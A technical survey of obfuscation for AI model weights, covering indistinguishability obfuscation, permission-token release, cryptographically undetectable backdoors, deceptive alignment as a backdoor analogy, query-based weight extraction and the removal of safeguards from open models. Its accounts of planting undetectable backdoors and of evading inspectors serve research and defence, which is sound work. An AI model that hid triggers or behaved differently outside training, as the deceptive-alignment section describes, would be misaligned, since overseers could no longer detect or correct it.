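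Wee also used a slightly weaker definition, which lets the simulator grow as the required accuracy increases. Obfuscating all programs remains impossible under this definition, so the positive result for point functions depends on how simple they are. That result covers only attackers who output a single bit. Goldwasser and Kalai showed that any obfuscator for point functions also withstands side information that is independent of a randomly chosen password.

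Even perfect obfuscation wouldn't protect a weak password, because the attacker can still guess. There are about 209 billion passwords of eight lower-case letters, and a computer testing a million a second would try them all in 58 hours. The virtual black-box property guarantees only that reading the code gives the attacker no better method than guessing.

Canetti and Dakdouk's *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output* constructs obfuscators for programs that return a fixed string on one input and zeros on all others. The program C in the impossibility proof is of this kind, so it is possible to hide C alone. The attack works because the attacker also has D, which contains the same secrets and can test C's code.

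## What weaker obfuscation can hide, from attackers and from auditors

No obfuscator can ensure that every program's code reveals no more than queries to the program would. Cryptographers have theoretical constructions for a weaker form of obfuscation, called indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). A developer might use iO to release a model that works only with the developer's permission, and a dishonest developer might use it to hide a flaw from customers who have all the weights.

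### What indistinguishability obfuscation promises

Barak and colleagues proposed iO in the same 2001 paper that proved perfect obfuscation impossible. An iO obfuscator O has to meet the same conditions on function and size as a perfect one, but its security condition compares two programs with each other instead of comparing code with queries. If C₁ and C₂ are the same size and give the same output on every input, then for every efficient algorithm A,

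|Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]| is negligible.

Suppose two programs have the same length, but one computes x² − 9 and the other computes (x − 3)(x + 3). After obfuscation, no one can efficiently tell which formula the code came from. The definition doesn't require the obfuscator to hide anything that both programs reveal.

The impossibility proof therefore does not apply to iO. The proof relies on a program whose secrets anyone can recover from any version of its code, and iO doesn't have to hide such secrets.

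### Why no program of the same size hides more

This promise doesn't guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden, which makes it sound too weak to be useful. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) gives a definition that is easier to interpret. An obfuscator is best-possible if anything someone can efficiently learn from O(C₁), they could also efficiently learn from any program C₂ of the same size that computes the same function. The paper proves that every efficient iO obfuscator meets this definition.

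To prove this, suppose an algorithm L extracts some information from O(C₁). Someone who has only C₂ can obfuscate it and run L on O(C₂). The output must be essentially the same as for O(C₁), because otherwise L would distinguish the two obfuscated circuits. So C₂ already leaks whatever O(C₁) leaks. The obfuscator must be efficient because the person with C₂ has to run it.

A developer can benefit from this without knowing the best way to hide a secret. Suppose there is a way to write a program that conceals its key but makes the program ten times as long. The developer can pad an ordinary version to the same length with useless instructions and then apply iO, and the result leaks no more than the key-hiding version would. For example, Wee's method hides the password in a login check under a strong assumption. Under the same assumption, iO would also hide the password if the developer first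 padded the ordinary check to the size of Wee's version.

### When the best possible is not much

If every equivalent program reveals a secret, the best-possible one reveals it too. Goldwasser and Rothblum illustrate this with ordered binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts that read the bits of an input in a fixed order and never go back. Every function has a unique smallest diagram, which a computer can quickly find from any equivalent diagram of reasonable size. An obfuscator can therefore output the smallest diagram. Its output is the same for all equivalent diagrams, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power can't tell which one the developer started with.

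For a check that accepts only the password 1011, the smallest diagram compares the input bit by bit with 1011 and rejects it at the first wrong bit, so anyone can read the password from the diagram. The obfuscator satisfies the definition perfectly but hides nothing, because anyone can reduce any other diagram for this function to this one. The password is safe only if the developer can use a more general kind of program, such as Wee's.

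Barak and colleagues gave a similar example for general circuits. Their obfuscator finds and outputs the smallest circuit that computes the same function, though it would take far too long to run. It satisfies the iO condition even though the smallest circuit may clearly show how the function works.

Goldwasser and Rothblum also showed that general iO almost certainly has to rely on limits to the attacker's computing power. Suppose an efficient obfuscator produced the same outputs with the same probabilities for any two equivalent logical formulas. Someone could prove that a complicated formula is never true by giving random choices that make the obfuscator produce the same output for it as for an obviously false formula. This would be a proof because formulas that compute different functions can never have the same obfuscated version. Every formula that is never true would then have a short,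 easily checked proof of this, which most complexity theorists think is impossible.

### The 2021 construction and its cost

The first candidate for general iO, published in 2013, relied on an assumption that cryptographers later broke. In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published a construction based on four assumptions already studied in other contexts.

| Assumption | What has to be hard |
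|---|---|
| Learning with errors | Solving linear equations when every equation has a small random error |
| Learning parity with noise | Solving linear equations when a small share of them are completely wrong |
| Symmetric external Diffie–Hellman | Telling certain combinations of secret numbers from random ones in groups built from elliptic curves |
| A very simple pseudorandom generator | Telling its output from random bits, although each output bit depends on only a few input bits |

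An efficient attack on any of these problems would leave the construction without a proof of security, as happened to the 2013 design. A large quantum computer could solve the Diffie–Hellman problem. Other constructions might withstand quantum computers, but their assumptions are less well established.

The best-known measurements of obfuscation's time and storage requirements date from 2017 and concern earlier designs. Researchers obfuscated a function that outputs 1 only if all 32 of its input bits are 1. This took 23.5 minutes and produced an 11.6-gigabyte program that ran in 77 milliseconds. A plain table of all 2³² answers would take up about 0.54 gigabytes. An obfuscated version of AES would have taken up about 18 million gigabytes and needed 272 years to run once.

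In principle, iO also works for neural networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) converts a network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The conversion to a circuit requires rounding the inputs. If the network's output changes at most L times as fast as its input, rounding to k bits changes the output by at most L/2^k. With L = 100 and k = 20, that is less than 0.0001. But a language model performs billions of multiplications for each token, many more than AES, so no one could obfuscate one unless obfuscation became far more efficient than it was in 2017.

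### A model that needs a token for every input

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), short for "open-access, monetizable, loyal", proposes a form of release between an open download and a hosted service. Users run the model on their own machines but need a permission token from the owner for each input.

To run the model on an input x, the user computes a short string h(x) tied to x and sends it to the owner. If the owner approves, the owner uses a secret key to compute a token p from h(x) and sends it back. The released model takes both x and p. Its answer is close to the original model's if the token is valid and poor otherwise.

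A hospital could use such a model without showing the owner its patients' records, because h(x) can conceal x. Cheng and colleagues list the enforcement of safety rules among the benefits, but an owner who sees only h(x) can't tell whether a request is harmful, and so can control only who uses the model and how often.

Cheng and colleagues define security with two games. In both, the attacker has the released model and can obtain up to N tokens. In the forgery game, the attacker wins by producing a token that works on a new input. In the extraction game, the attacker wins by building a separate model that gives good answers without tokens.

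The obvious design uses a digital signature as the token and places a check in front of the original model M:

released model(x, p) = M(x) if p is a valid signature on h(x), and an error message otherwise.

An attacker with the code can find this check and delete it, which leaves M. The signature scheme is still secure, but the check runs on the attacker's machine and M works without it.

### How many authorised answers are too many

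Cheng and colleagues prove that no design is secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited tokens, who could record or learn all the answers. They also estimate how many answers are enough. Suppose the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and the attacker fits a model of the same type to N authorised answers on random inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the copy's average squared error is at most ε once

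N ≥ C·(d + log(1/δ))/ε².

Here C is a constant, and d is the pseudo-dimension, which measures how many different functions this type of model can fit. If d is 1 million, ε is 0.1 and δ is 1%, the formula gives about 100 million times C answers. Halving the allowed squared error would quadruple that number, but changing δ would hardly affect it.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that an owner must issue fewer tokens than this, which would stop the attack in the theorem but not necessarily a better one. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov copied their largest network with about 3 million queries. For the same network and accuracy, the formula gives about 10³⁵ answers if d equals the number of parameters and C is 1. They needed far fewer because they chose their queries carefully, which a customer buying tokens could also do. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how many tokens an owner can safely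 issue.

### A gap in the proof

They also prove that iO and a secure signature scheme are enough to build such a model. The proof applies iO to the obvious design, after replacing the error message with random-looking or otherwise useless output.

The part about forgery is sound, but it doesn't need obfuscation, which matters only for extraction. The program contains only the public key for checking signatures, so an attacker who read all of it still could not sign anything.

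For extraction, Cheng and colleagues compare the obvious program with an equivalent one that thoroughly entangles the check with the model. After obfuscation, no one can efficiently tell the two apart, so an attack that removed the check from one would also work on the other. They say this would contradict how the entangled program was built.

This assumes that an entangled program can stop an attacker from extracting the model, which is what the theorem was supposed to prove. iO guarantees only that the released program leaks no more than the best equivalent program of its size. If an attacker can extract the model from every such program, iO does not protect it, just as it did not protect the password in the decision diagram.

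A stronger tool, differing-inputs obfuscation, would close the gap. It makes two programs indistinguishable whenever no efficient algorithm can find an input on which they differ, even if such inputs exist. The obvious program differs from one that always returns useless output only when the user supplies a valid token, and producing a token without the owner's help means forging a signature. To someone with no tokens, the obfuscated model would therefore look the same as a program that contains no model. Someone who requested tokens for a fixed list of inputs would learn only the answers on that list.

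Ordinary iO doesn't cover this comparison, because valid tokens exist and so the two programs are not equivalent. Differing-inputs obfuscation is a stronger assumption, since iO is the special case in which the programs never differ. The 2021 construction has a proof only for iO.

Ordinary iO is enough if a single password unlocks the whole model. Let G be a pseudorandom generator that turns a 128-bit password into 256 bits that look random. The program stores v = G(s) for a secret password s, and runs the model only if the user enters a password that G turns into v. If we replace v with 256 truly random bits, no efficient attacker can notice the change, but the probability that any password produces the new v is at most 2¹²⁸/2²⁵⁶ = 2⁻¹²⁸. The program then almost certainly never runs the model, so it is equivalent to one that always returns useless output, and iO makes the obfuscated versions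 of the two indistinguishable. Kalavasis and colleagues use the same technique in a proof about backdoors. However, a customer who buys the password can use the model on every input and share the password with others.

One could try to repeat this argument for every possible input. The owner would have to compute tokens with a puncturable pseudorandom function, whose key can be altered so that it no longer reveals the output at one chosen input. The attacker has a tiny chance of noticing each change, and these chances add up. There are about 2¹⁶⁶⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so the chance of noticing each change would have to be well below 2⁻¹⁶⁶⁰⁰. Cryptographers sometimes assume security this strong and use longer keys to achieve it, but that would make an already impractical program even larger. The theorem may therefore be true for a modified design, but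 the published proof does not derive it from ordinary iO.

### Backdoors that an inspector cannot see

The customer may also have reason to distrust the developer, who could plant a backdoor, a hidden change that makes a model misbehave on inputs containing a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company could secretly sell applicants advice on how to alter the last digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves them. Testing the model on ordinary applications would not reveal the backdoor.

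In their definition, a backdoor comes with a key that lets its holder change any input slightly to get a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Here "black-box" and "white-box" describe the inspector's access, not the attacker's. Some backdoors are also non-replicable, meaning that seeing altered inputs doesn't help anyone without the key make new ones.

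Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, a developer can plant a non-replicable backdoor in any classifier without a black-box inspector being able to detect it. The inspector can't efficiently find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This guarantee doesn't cover an inspector with the weights, who might find the added signature check, just as an attacker can find the check in the obvious OML design.

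"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that even a white-box inspector can fail to detect a backdoor in two simple kinds of model. Both kinds pass the data through a layer of random weights. A dishonest developer runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The developer can then show the customer those numbers, because no efficient test can tell them from honest ones.

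Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to neural networks in general, but only if honest developers also obfuscate their networks before release, which they might do to protect trade secrets or private training data. A customer would then have to tell a backdoored network from an honest one when both are obfuscated. They also extended the result to language models, assuming there is a way to hide a message in ordinary text, but did not prove that those backdoors are non-replicable.

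| Model | What the inspector has | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Queries only | Secure digital signatures |
| Random Fourier features | Weights, training data and random numbers | Certain problems about lattices are hard |
| Random ReLU network with one hidden layer | Weights, training data and random numbers | Finding certain patterns planted in random data is hard |
| Any neural network that its developer obfuscates | Architecture and weights | iO and one-way functions |

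These results limit what an inspector can learn from white-box access. The inspector can compute the network's output and gradients for any chosen input but doesn't know which inputs to choose. Goldwasser and colleagues similarly conclude that if a training method for perfectly robust classifiers had an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest developer could use the backdoor to make a classifier that looks just as robust but misclassifies an adversarial version of every input.

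No one has shown that a developer could do this to a modern language model in practice. The first white-box results apply to much simpler networks, and the general result requires iO.

### Inspecting the code and the trigger together

An inspector might do better by checking each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, Alignment Research Center, 2024) analyses this as a game. The attacker chooses a function f and a distribution of inputs, then receives a random input x* as the trigger. The attacker next chooses a second function f* that differs from f on x* but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

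The game needs a random trigger. If the attacker could choose the trigger before choosing f, they could make f the unusual function and f* the normal one, and the defender couldn't tell which had the backdoor.

Christiano and colleagues found that a defender with unlimited computing power wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that the allowed functions can label in every possible way. The defender labels a small random sample of inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from the labeled sample, and uses the new function to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The sample will probably contain no inputs on which the backdoor changed the answer, so the prediction tends to match the original function. The defender repeats this several times and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree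 with the suspect function's answer.

This takes too long for many kinds of function. If iO and one-way functions exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss against every program of reasonable size. The attacker can win with a program that differs from the original on just one of 2^n possible inputs, and the defender can't detect the change even when given the complete code and that input.

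Some simpler programs, such as decision trees, are easy to defend. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and ends at a leaf containing the answer. If the input bits are random, the chance of reaching a particular leaf after k questions is 1/2^k. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance of needing at least 30 questions is at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. A backdoor that affects only very rare inputs can usually be reached only after a long series of questions, so the defender can flag any input that needs unusually many. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the program reached its answer.

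They study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to behave differently otherwise. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their iO construction, though a trained network could be hard to read in a less formal sense. An inspector of such a system might also have the training data and a record of the whole training process. This history could be more useful than the finished weights alone, since in their construction a defender who knew the original key could easily identify the trigger.

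### Backdoors planted through the data

An attacker who can only contribute training data has fewer ways to hide a backdoor. Suppose the attacker adds examples that teach a model to misbehave whenever an input satisfies a secret rule. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that the training procedure has then learned the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way.

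Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. For the first rule, the key was a single position in the input, and the attacker's success rose together with the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule. For the second, the key made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, and neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

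The defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which may be hard to get before an attack. The result also doesn't cover attackers who control the random numbers used in training or write the weights directly, as in the cryptographic backdoors. An inspector can therefore learn something from where a model came from that isn't available from its weights.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

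A customer who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest the developer could prove it ran the agreed training algorithm, using random numbers the customer supplied or helped generate. This would prevent tampering with those numbers. But producing the proof takes considerably more work than training the model, and the customer has to know which algorithm to ask for.

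The customer could also train the model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a developer can make the signature-based backdoors survive such training, but leave open whether the white-box ones can survive it too. The customer could instead add random noise to each input to destroy the small change that activates the backdoor. This works if the customer knows how large that change can be. But a developer who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change, and the noise needed to destroy it might make the model useless.

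Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, rely on mathematical patterns in the correct answers. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is a linear function of the input bits, so that for any string r,

f(x) = f(x ⊕ r) ⊕ f(r).

To check an input x, the customer picks a random r, asks the model about x ⊕ r and r, and combines the two answers. Each question on its own is a random input, so if the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, the combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time, even if x is the trigger. The customer can repeat this 11 times with a new random r each time and take the majority answer, which will be wrong about three times in 100 million.

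The method needs only queries and works whether or not there is a backdoor. According to Christiano and colleagues, the paper gives efficient defences of this kind when the correct answer is an almost linear or almost polynomial function of the input. There is no obvious equivalent for language models, because the right answer to a question rarely follows from the answers to random questions.

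## Whether the impossibility proof limits the protection of released weights

Neural networks are programs, and the impossibility theorem of Barak and colleagues covers some of them, but it doesn't show that any model in use is impossible to obfuscate. It therefore doesn't prove that released weights can't be protected. However, even a perfect obfuscator would leave many attacks on a released model open.

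### Some neural networks are impossible to obfuscate

If factoring large numbers is hard, Barak and colleagues' counterexample fits in a constant-depth threshold circuit, which is a simple neural network. *Perfect diffusion is TC0* (2025) defines a threshold gate as a binary neuron. For example, a single gate with weights of 1, −1 and 1 can recognise the input 101 by testing whether x₁ − x₂ + x₃ is at least 2.

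ReLUs can do the same job. If s is a whole number, then

max(0, s − 1) − max(0, s − 2)

equals 1 when s is at least 2, and 0 otherwise. Two ReLUs can therefore replace each gate, which turns the unobfuscatable circuit into an unobfuscatable network. Kalavasis and colleagues likewise rely on conversions between circuits and networks in both directions.

This network takes bits as input. If it also accepted fractions, an attacker might find its secrets by looking for kinks in its output, and a function that gives up its secrets to queries is no counterexample. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, describe a construction that could close this gap. Given a function f on bits, they build a network that takes a list z of real numbers and computes

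max(0, f(sign z) − bad(z)).

Here sign z turns each positive number into 1 and every other number into 0, and bad(z) is large whenever some number is too close to zero to convert reliably. The formula for bad(z) doesn't depend on f, so an attacker learns no more from a query with fractions than from a query with bits. Applying this to Barak and colleagues' circuit should give an unobfuscatable network that accepts any real numbers, although that is an inference, not a published theorem.

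Therefore, no method can guarantee black-box security for every neural network. A vendor could not keep a promise to provide it for every model its customers supplied.

### Transformers and threshold circuits

Language models are transformers, and computer scientists have compared what transformers and circuits can compute. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size can solve. AC⁰ is defined the same way, but its circuits have no threshold gates. PTIME contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time.

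*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results showing that a transformer that answers without intermediate reasoning steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, if the number of bits in its calculations grows like the logarithm of the input's length. This means that a threshold circuit can do whatever such a transformer does. Extending the impossibility theorem to transformers requires a different result, that a transformer can do what the unobfuscatable circuit does.

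*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) explains why the reverse is harder to prove. Attention compares pairs of tokens, so with 1,000 tokens a transformer makes about a million comparisons per layer. A circuit of polynomial size could have a billion gates for the same input. Adding filler tokens to the input gives the transformer enough computation to simulate the circuit.

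| Kind of transformer | What it can compute | Does an unobfuscatable one exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic precision, no reasoning steps | At most TC⁰ | Doesn't follow |
| The same, with internal vectors that lengthen with the input | Exactly TC⁰ | Yes |
| The same, with filler tokens | Exactly TC⁰ | Yes |
| Constant precision, with filler tokens | Exactly AC⁰ | Not by this proof |
| Logarithmic precision, with many reasoning steps | Exactly PTIME | Yes, if users can't see the steps |

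The last column is an inference from these results and Barak and colleagues' theorem, and it assumes that factoring is hard. The equalities for filler tokens apply to circuits that a simple algorithm can generate for each input length, so a developer might have to supply the secret strings as fixed text before every input. The result for reasoning steps uses an idealised form of attention.

These theorems describe how computing power grows as inputs get longer. A real model has a fixed size and a limited context window, perhaps 256,000 tokens, so none of them classifies an individual model. Perfect obfuscation is also defined for a family of programs. The definition is trivial to satisfy for one fixed model, because the simulator, which is supposed to have only query access, could have the whole model built in. A developer would have to ask whether a family of models, such as all those its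 training run might have produced, can be obfuscated.

### Whether a language model resembles the counterexample

The counterexample has two parts. One outputs a secret string b when given another secret string a, and the other tests whether a program it receives does the same.

A language model could easily contain something like the first part, for instance if it has memorised a rare string from its training data or if someone has planted a backdoor. It is hard to see how ordinary training would produce the second part. The model would have to run other programs and compare their output with its own secret, without revealing that secret to someone who asks for it.

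A model's code is also too long to give to the model as input. Seven billion 16-bit weights take up 14 gigabytes, while an input of 256,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds about half a megabyte, so the code is about 26,000 times too long. The code could instead be submitted one gate at a time, as in the proof for circuits, but that requires functions that compute on encrypted bits under a hidden key. A developer could add such functions to a model, but one who wanted to protect the model would have no reason to.

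This suggests that the proof doesn't apply to ordinary language models, but it doesn't show that someone could obfuscate one. If indistinguishability obfuscation exists, a stronger result by Bitansky and colleagues, for attackers with side information, might still apply, since it covers every family of functions whose outputs are hard enough to compress. A model that could encrypt messages under a hidden key would probably qualify. Ordinary prose is far more predictable than ciphertext, but a model's answers to strange inputs might not be. Attackers would often have side information, since many developers publish several models that started from the same weights.

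Barak and colleagues, who proved the impossibility theorem, call the black-box approach to general-purpose obfuscators "inherently flawed", but they add that programs might still be unintelligible "in some meaningful and precise sense".

### When queries already reveal everything

At the other extreme, anyone with query access can reconstruct some functions exactly, so obfuscating them is trivial but protects nothing.

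Small pieces of a transformer are in this position. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) study a single attention head that takes a sequence of vectors and returns one number. A matrix W determines how the head divides its attention among the vectors, and a vector v determines what each of them contributes. If the sequence contains only one vector x, then x gets all the attention and the output is x·v, so finding v takes d such queries when the vectors have length d.

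The attacker then uses sequences of two vectors to find W. Suppose v is (2, 1), and the attacker submits (2, 0) followed by (1, 0). These contribute 4 and 2, so if the first gets a share α of the attention, the output is

4α + 2(1 − α) = 2 + 2α.

An output of 3.245 means that α is 0.6225. The head computes its shares with the softmax function, which the attacker can reverse to find the top left entry of W, ln(0.6225/0.3775) = 0.5. Finding every entry takes d² queries, or about 16.8 million for vectors of length d = 4,096.

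Real models have many heads side by side, and the attacker sees only their total. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that different weights can then define the same function, so queries can't always identify the original ones. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, recover the simplest equivalent set of heads instead. They submit one altered vector followed by m copies of another. Compared with a single unaltered vector, each head changes the output by

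c·r/(m + r),

where c and r are unknown numbers that differ from head to head. As m increases, these contributions shrink at different rates, and measurements at 2H values of m are enough to separate H heads. The whole attack takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, or about 2.1 billion for 32 heads and vectors of length 4,096. It assumes exact outputs, and covers one layer that accepts any vectors the attacker likes.

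Losing the original weights doesn't matter for obfuscation. A developer could release the simplified heads as a perfect obfuscation of the real ones, and an attacker would learn nothing new from them.

### Where large models fall

Chen and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can learn every ReLU network above a certain constant depth, even approximately and with queries of its choice, if either of two standard cryptographic assumptions holds. This is because such networks can compute pseudorandom functions. Networks with one hidden layer can be learned from queries, and Chen and colleagues leave open at what depth between these learning becomes hard. Their theorem is about the hardest networks of each depth, so a network trained on text may be much easier to learn.

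*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, by Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), offers some evidence that language models are easier to learn from queries. The result concerns a table with a row for every prompt and a column for every combination of a continuation and a next token. Each entry is the logit that the model gives that token after that prompt and continuation. If the table has rank d, the model's logits after any prompt are a weighted sum of its logits after the same d prompts. Golowich and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can use queries that return logits to learn any model whose table is close enough to low rank.

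Real models don't yet meet the theorem's conditions. For OLMo2-1b, a small open model, the error of the best rank-d approximation fell roughly in proportion to 1/d^0.1, so halving the error would take about 1,000 times the rank. The theorem requires the error to fall like 1/d^C for some large constant C. If C were 5, raising the rank by about 15% would halve the error. Golowich and colleagues also ran a simplified version of their algorithm on a tiny story-writing model. The copy produced readable but odd sentences, such as one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

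Even where the theorem applies, the copy only has to match the original on text that the original is likely to produce. The copy could therefore completely miss a backdoor with a random trigger. Distillation has the same limitation, although it works even with poor queries. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) cites an attack that copied language classifiers using random or unrelated text.

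A large language model therefore probably has both learnable and unlearnable parts. Its everyday behaviour seems largely learnable by querying the model, while its exact weights, hidden triggers and rarest responses may be impossible to learn that way. No one has proved this division for any commercial model. If it is right, perfect obfuscation could protect the weights, triggers and rare responses but would add little protection for everyday behaviour.

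### If perfect obfuscation existed

Even for an ordinary cipher, whether an implementation counts as protected depends on what the attacker wants. In *White-Box Cryptography*, Saxena, Wyseur and Preneel (2008) show that some security goals for encryption and signatures hold when the attacker can only make queries but fail once the attacker has the code. They also show that an obfuscated implementation of one cipher can preserve a useful goal, security against attackers who see encryptions of messages they choose.

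If a developer had a perfect obfuscator for its language model, it could combine the model, its standing instructions and its filters into one program, obfuscate that program and publish the file. Anyone could then run the program privately, as often as they liked, but they could learn nothing from the code that they could not learn by querying it.

| Attack | Compared with openly released weights | Compared with a monitored service |
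|---|---|---|
| Exact extraction | Blocked, unless queries are enough | Easier, because nobody limits queries |
| Imitation | More expensive | Easier, for the same reason |
| Adversarial inputs | More expensive for images, little change for text | Easier |
| Removing safeguards by editing weights | Blocked | Still blocked |
| Predicting behaviour | Mostly left alone | Much easier |

These entries are inferences from the definition and from experiments on ordinary models, since nobody has such an obfuscator to test.

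A thief who only wanted to use the model would already have a working copy. To get the original weights, the thief would have to recover them from queries, and no known attack does that for a complete language model. Private access would help an attacker copy small networks, though. Ito and colleagues needed about 106 billion queries to copy a network with 14,000 parameters from its labels alone. With a private copy to query, a thousand computers each making a thousand queries a second would finish in about 29 hours without any provider noticing.

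An attacker would still have reason to train a surrogate that imitates the obfuscated program, because the attacker could edit the surrogate but not the program. With open weights, the attacker could skip imitation and edit the model directly. The developer could make imitation harder by having the program return text without probabilities, but could not limit how many answers the attacker collects.

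An attacker looking for adversarial inputs could no longer compute the gradient. For images, the attacker might need around 1,000 queries instead of a few gradient steps, which is a small obstacle for someone with a private copy. For text, query-only attacks already do about as well as those that use the weights. Adversarial inputs developed on other open models would still work.

Safeguards would gain the most from perfect obfuscation, because fine-tuning easily removes them from open weights. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counts about 7,000 public models fine-tuned to have no safeguards. Perfect obfuscation would prevent such editing from revealing anything new. If an attacker could edit the program to answer a forbidden question, they would have computed each bit of the answer from the code. By the definition of perfect obfuscation, someone could also compute each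 bit from queries to the unedited program. So if no feasible set of queries gets the answer past the filters, editing can't get it either.

The attacker could still train a surrogate and remove its refusals. That would take more work than fine-tuning the original, and the surrogate would lack any knowledge that never appeared in the program's outputs.

Obfuscation would do little to stop an attacker from predicting how the model behaves. The obfuscated program would have to give the same outputs as the deployed system, so an attacker could practice attacks on it. The adversary that beat KataGo never used KataGo's weights. Hiding the model's activations could slow such an attacker down, as it did in the football experiments. But combining the instructions and filters with the model would also help the attacker, because the program would include working copies of both. Someone with ordinary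 stolen weights has to guess the instructions and test the filters through the service.

### Harmful answers that remain within reach

An obfuscator has to preserve what the program computes. If some prompt x makes the model M give a harmful answer, then the obfuscated program O(M) gives the same answer:

O(M)(x) = M(x).

No obfuscator can remove this answer, however well it hides the weights. The attacker still has to find the input x that produces it, but can search in private, limited only by their hardware. In the *SoK* tests, the best query-only attack on each model succeeded on at least 71% of harmful requests.

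Strong filters would do better, but tests that look convincing for a hosted service may not be enough for a published file. One output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the result would still be consistent with a failure rate of about one in 5,000. At that rate, about 2,000 of ten million private attempts would succeed. If the same attempts were made through a hosted service, it could detect most of them and suspend the accounts.

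The developer also couldn't fix the problem by making the program count and limit its own uses, because the user could start again with a fresh copy. If the developer later discovered a flaw, it couldn't recall the file, just as it couldn't recall openly released weights.

Cheng and colleagues are more optimistic about controlling use. They agree that developers who publish weights today can't enforce safety rules, but see this as a gap in current technology. They propose requiring a permission token for every input. This would restore a limit on queries, but only because the user would have to contact the owner each time. A program that users can run freely doesn't require that contact, even if nobody can read it.

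According to Casper's account of misuse, people who generate images of child sexual abuse prefer open models because they can run them offline, where there are few opportunities for moderation. An obfuscated image generator would also run offline. If users couldn't remove its safeguards, it would be safer than an editable one, but nobody would be monitoring for prompts that got past them.

### What sealed hardware or a server changes

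The impossibility proof assumes the attacker has the program's complete code and can copy it and give it to another program as input. A sealed chip could prevent this by keeping a necessary part of the program inside. If the seal held, the attacker would have something close to a physical oracle, and the attack in the proof would fail because part of the code would be missing. Barak and colleagues mention earlier theoretical work on this kind of software protection.

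A chip can also keep a count that the user can't reset, or run only with the owner's approval, which no published file can do. But the owner then has to trust the chip's seal, and an attacker can measure the chip's power use or radiation. The theorem sets no limit on how well a chip can resist such measurements.

When a model runs on a remote server, the attacker never holds the program, and the owner can log requests, change the filters or shut the model down. The server can still give harmful answers, and customers can still train surrogates on its output, but the owner has a chance to notice and respond. Neither perfect obfuscation nor a sealed chip working offline would provide that chance.

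## Schemes for releasing usable but protected weights, and how they fared

Several groups have designed ways to let people run a model but not read its weights. Some disguise the weights in software, and others rely on sealed hardware or on encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. The software schemes have a long-standing precedent in white-box ciphers, programs meant to hide an encryption key from the person running them.

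### What happened to white-box ciphers

The 2002 design by Chow and colleagues turns AES into a network of lookup tables with the key built in. It scrambles the output of each table and reverses the scrambling at the input of the next. In 2004, cryptanalysts showed how to recover the key in about 2^30 steps, and later work reduced this to about 2^22. A second design added deliberate disturbances, but a 2010 attack broke it in about 2^17 steps. A third, from 2009, was broken in 2012. In 2013, researchers showed that a fourth was equivalent to the first.

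All these attacks required detailed knowledge of the tables. Companies therefore continued to sell white-box ciphers but kept the designs secret, ignoring Kerckhoffs's principle, so that an attacker would first have to reverse-engineer the program. *White-Box Cryptography: Don't Forget About Grey-Box Attacks* (Alpirez Bock, Bos and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that doesn't require this reverse-engineering.

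The attacker runs the program on random plaintexts and uses a standard debugging tool to record the memory accesses of each run, bit by bit. The attacker guesses one byte of the key and calculates, for each plaintext, one bit that the cipher would produce in its first round if the guess were right. The attacker sorts the recordings into two groups by the value of this bit and compares the groups' averages. If the guess is right, the averages differ when the program handles that bit, whereas a wrong guess makes the groups arbitrary and their averages similar. In one AES program, the difference reached 1, the largest possible value, for the right guess and stayed below 0.3 for a wrong one.

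This is power analysis without the noise, and it needed very few recordings:

| Program | Cipher | Recordings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wyseur challenge, 2007 | DES, an older standard | 65 |
| Hack.lu challenge, 2009 | AES, tables not scrambled | 16 |
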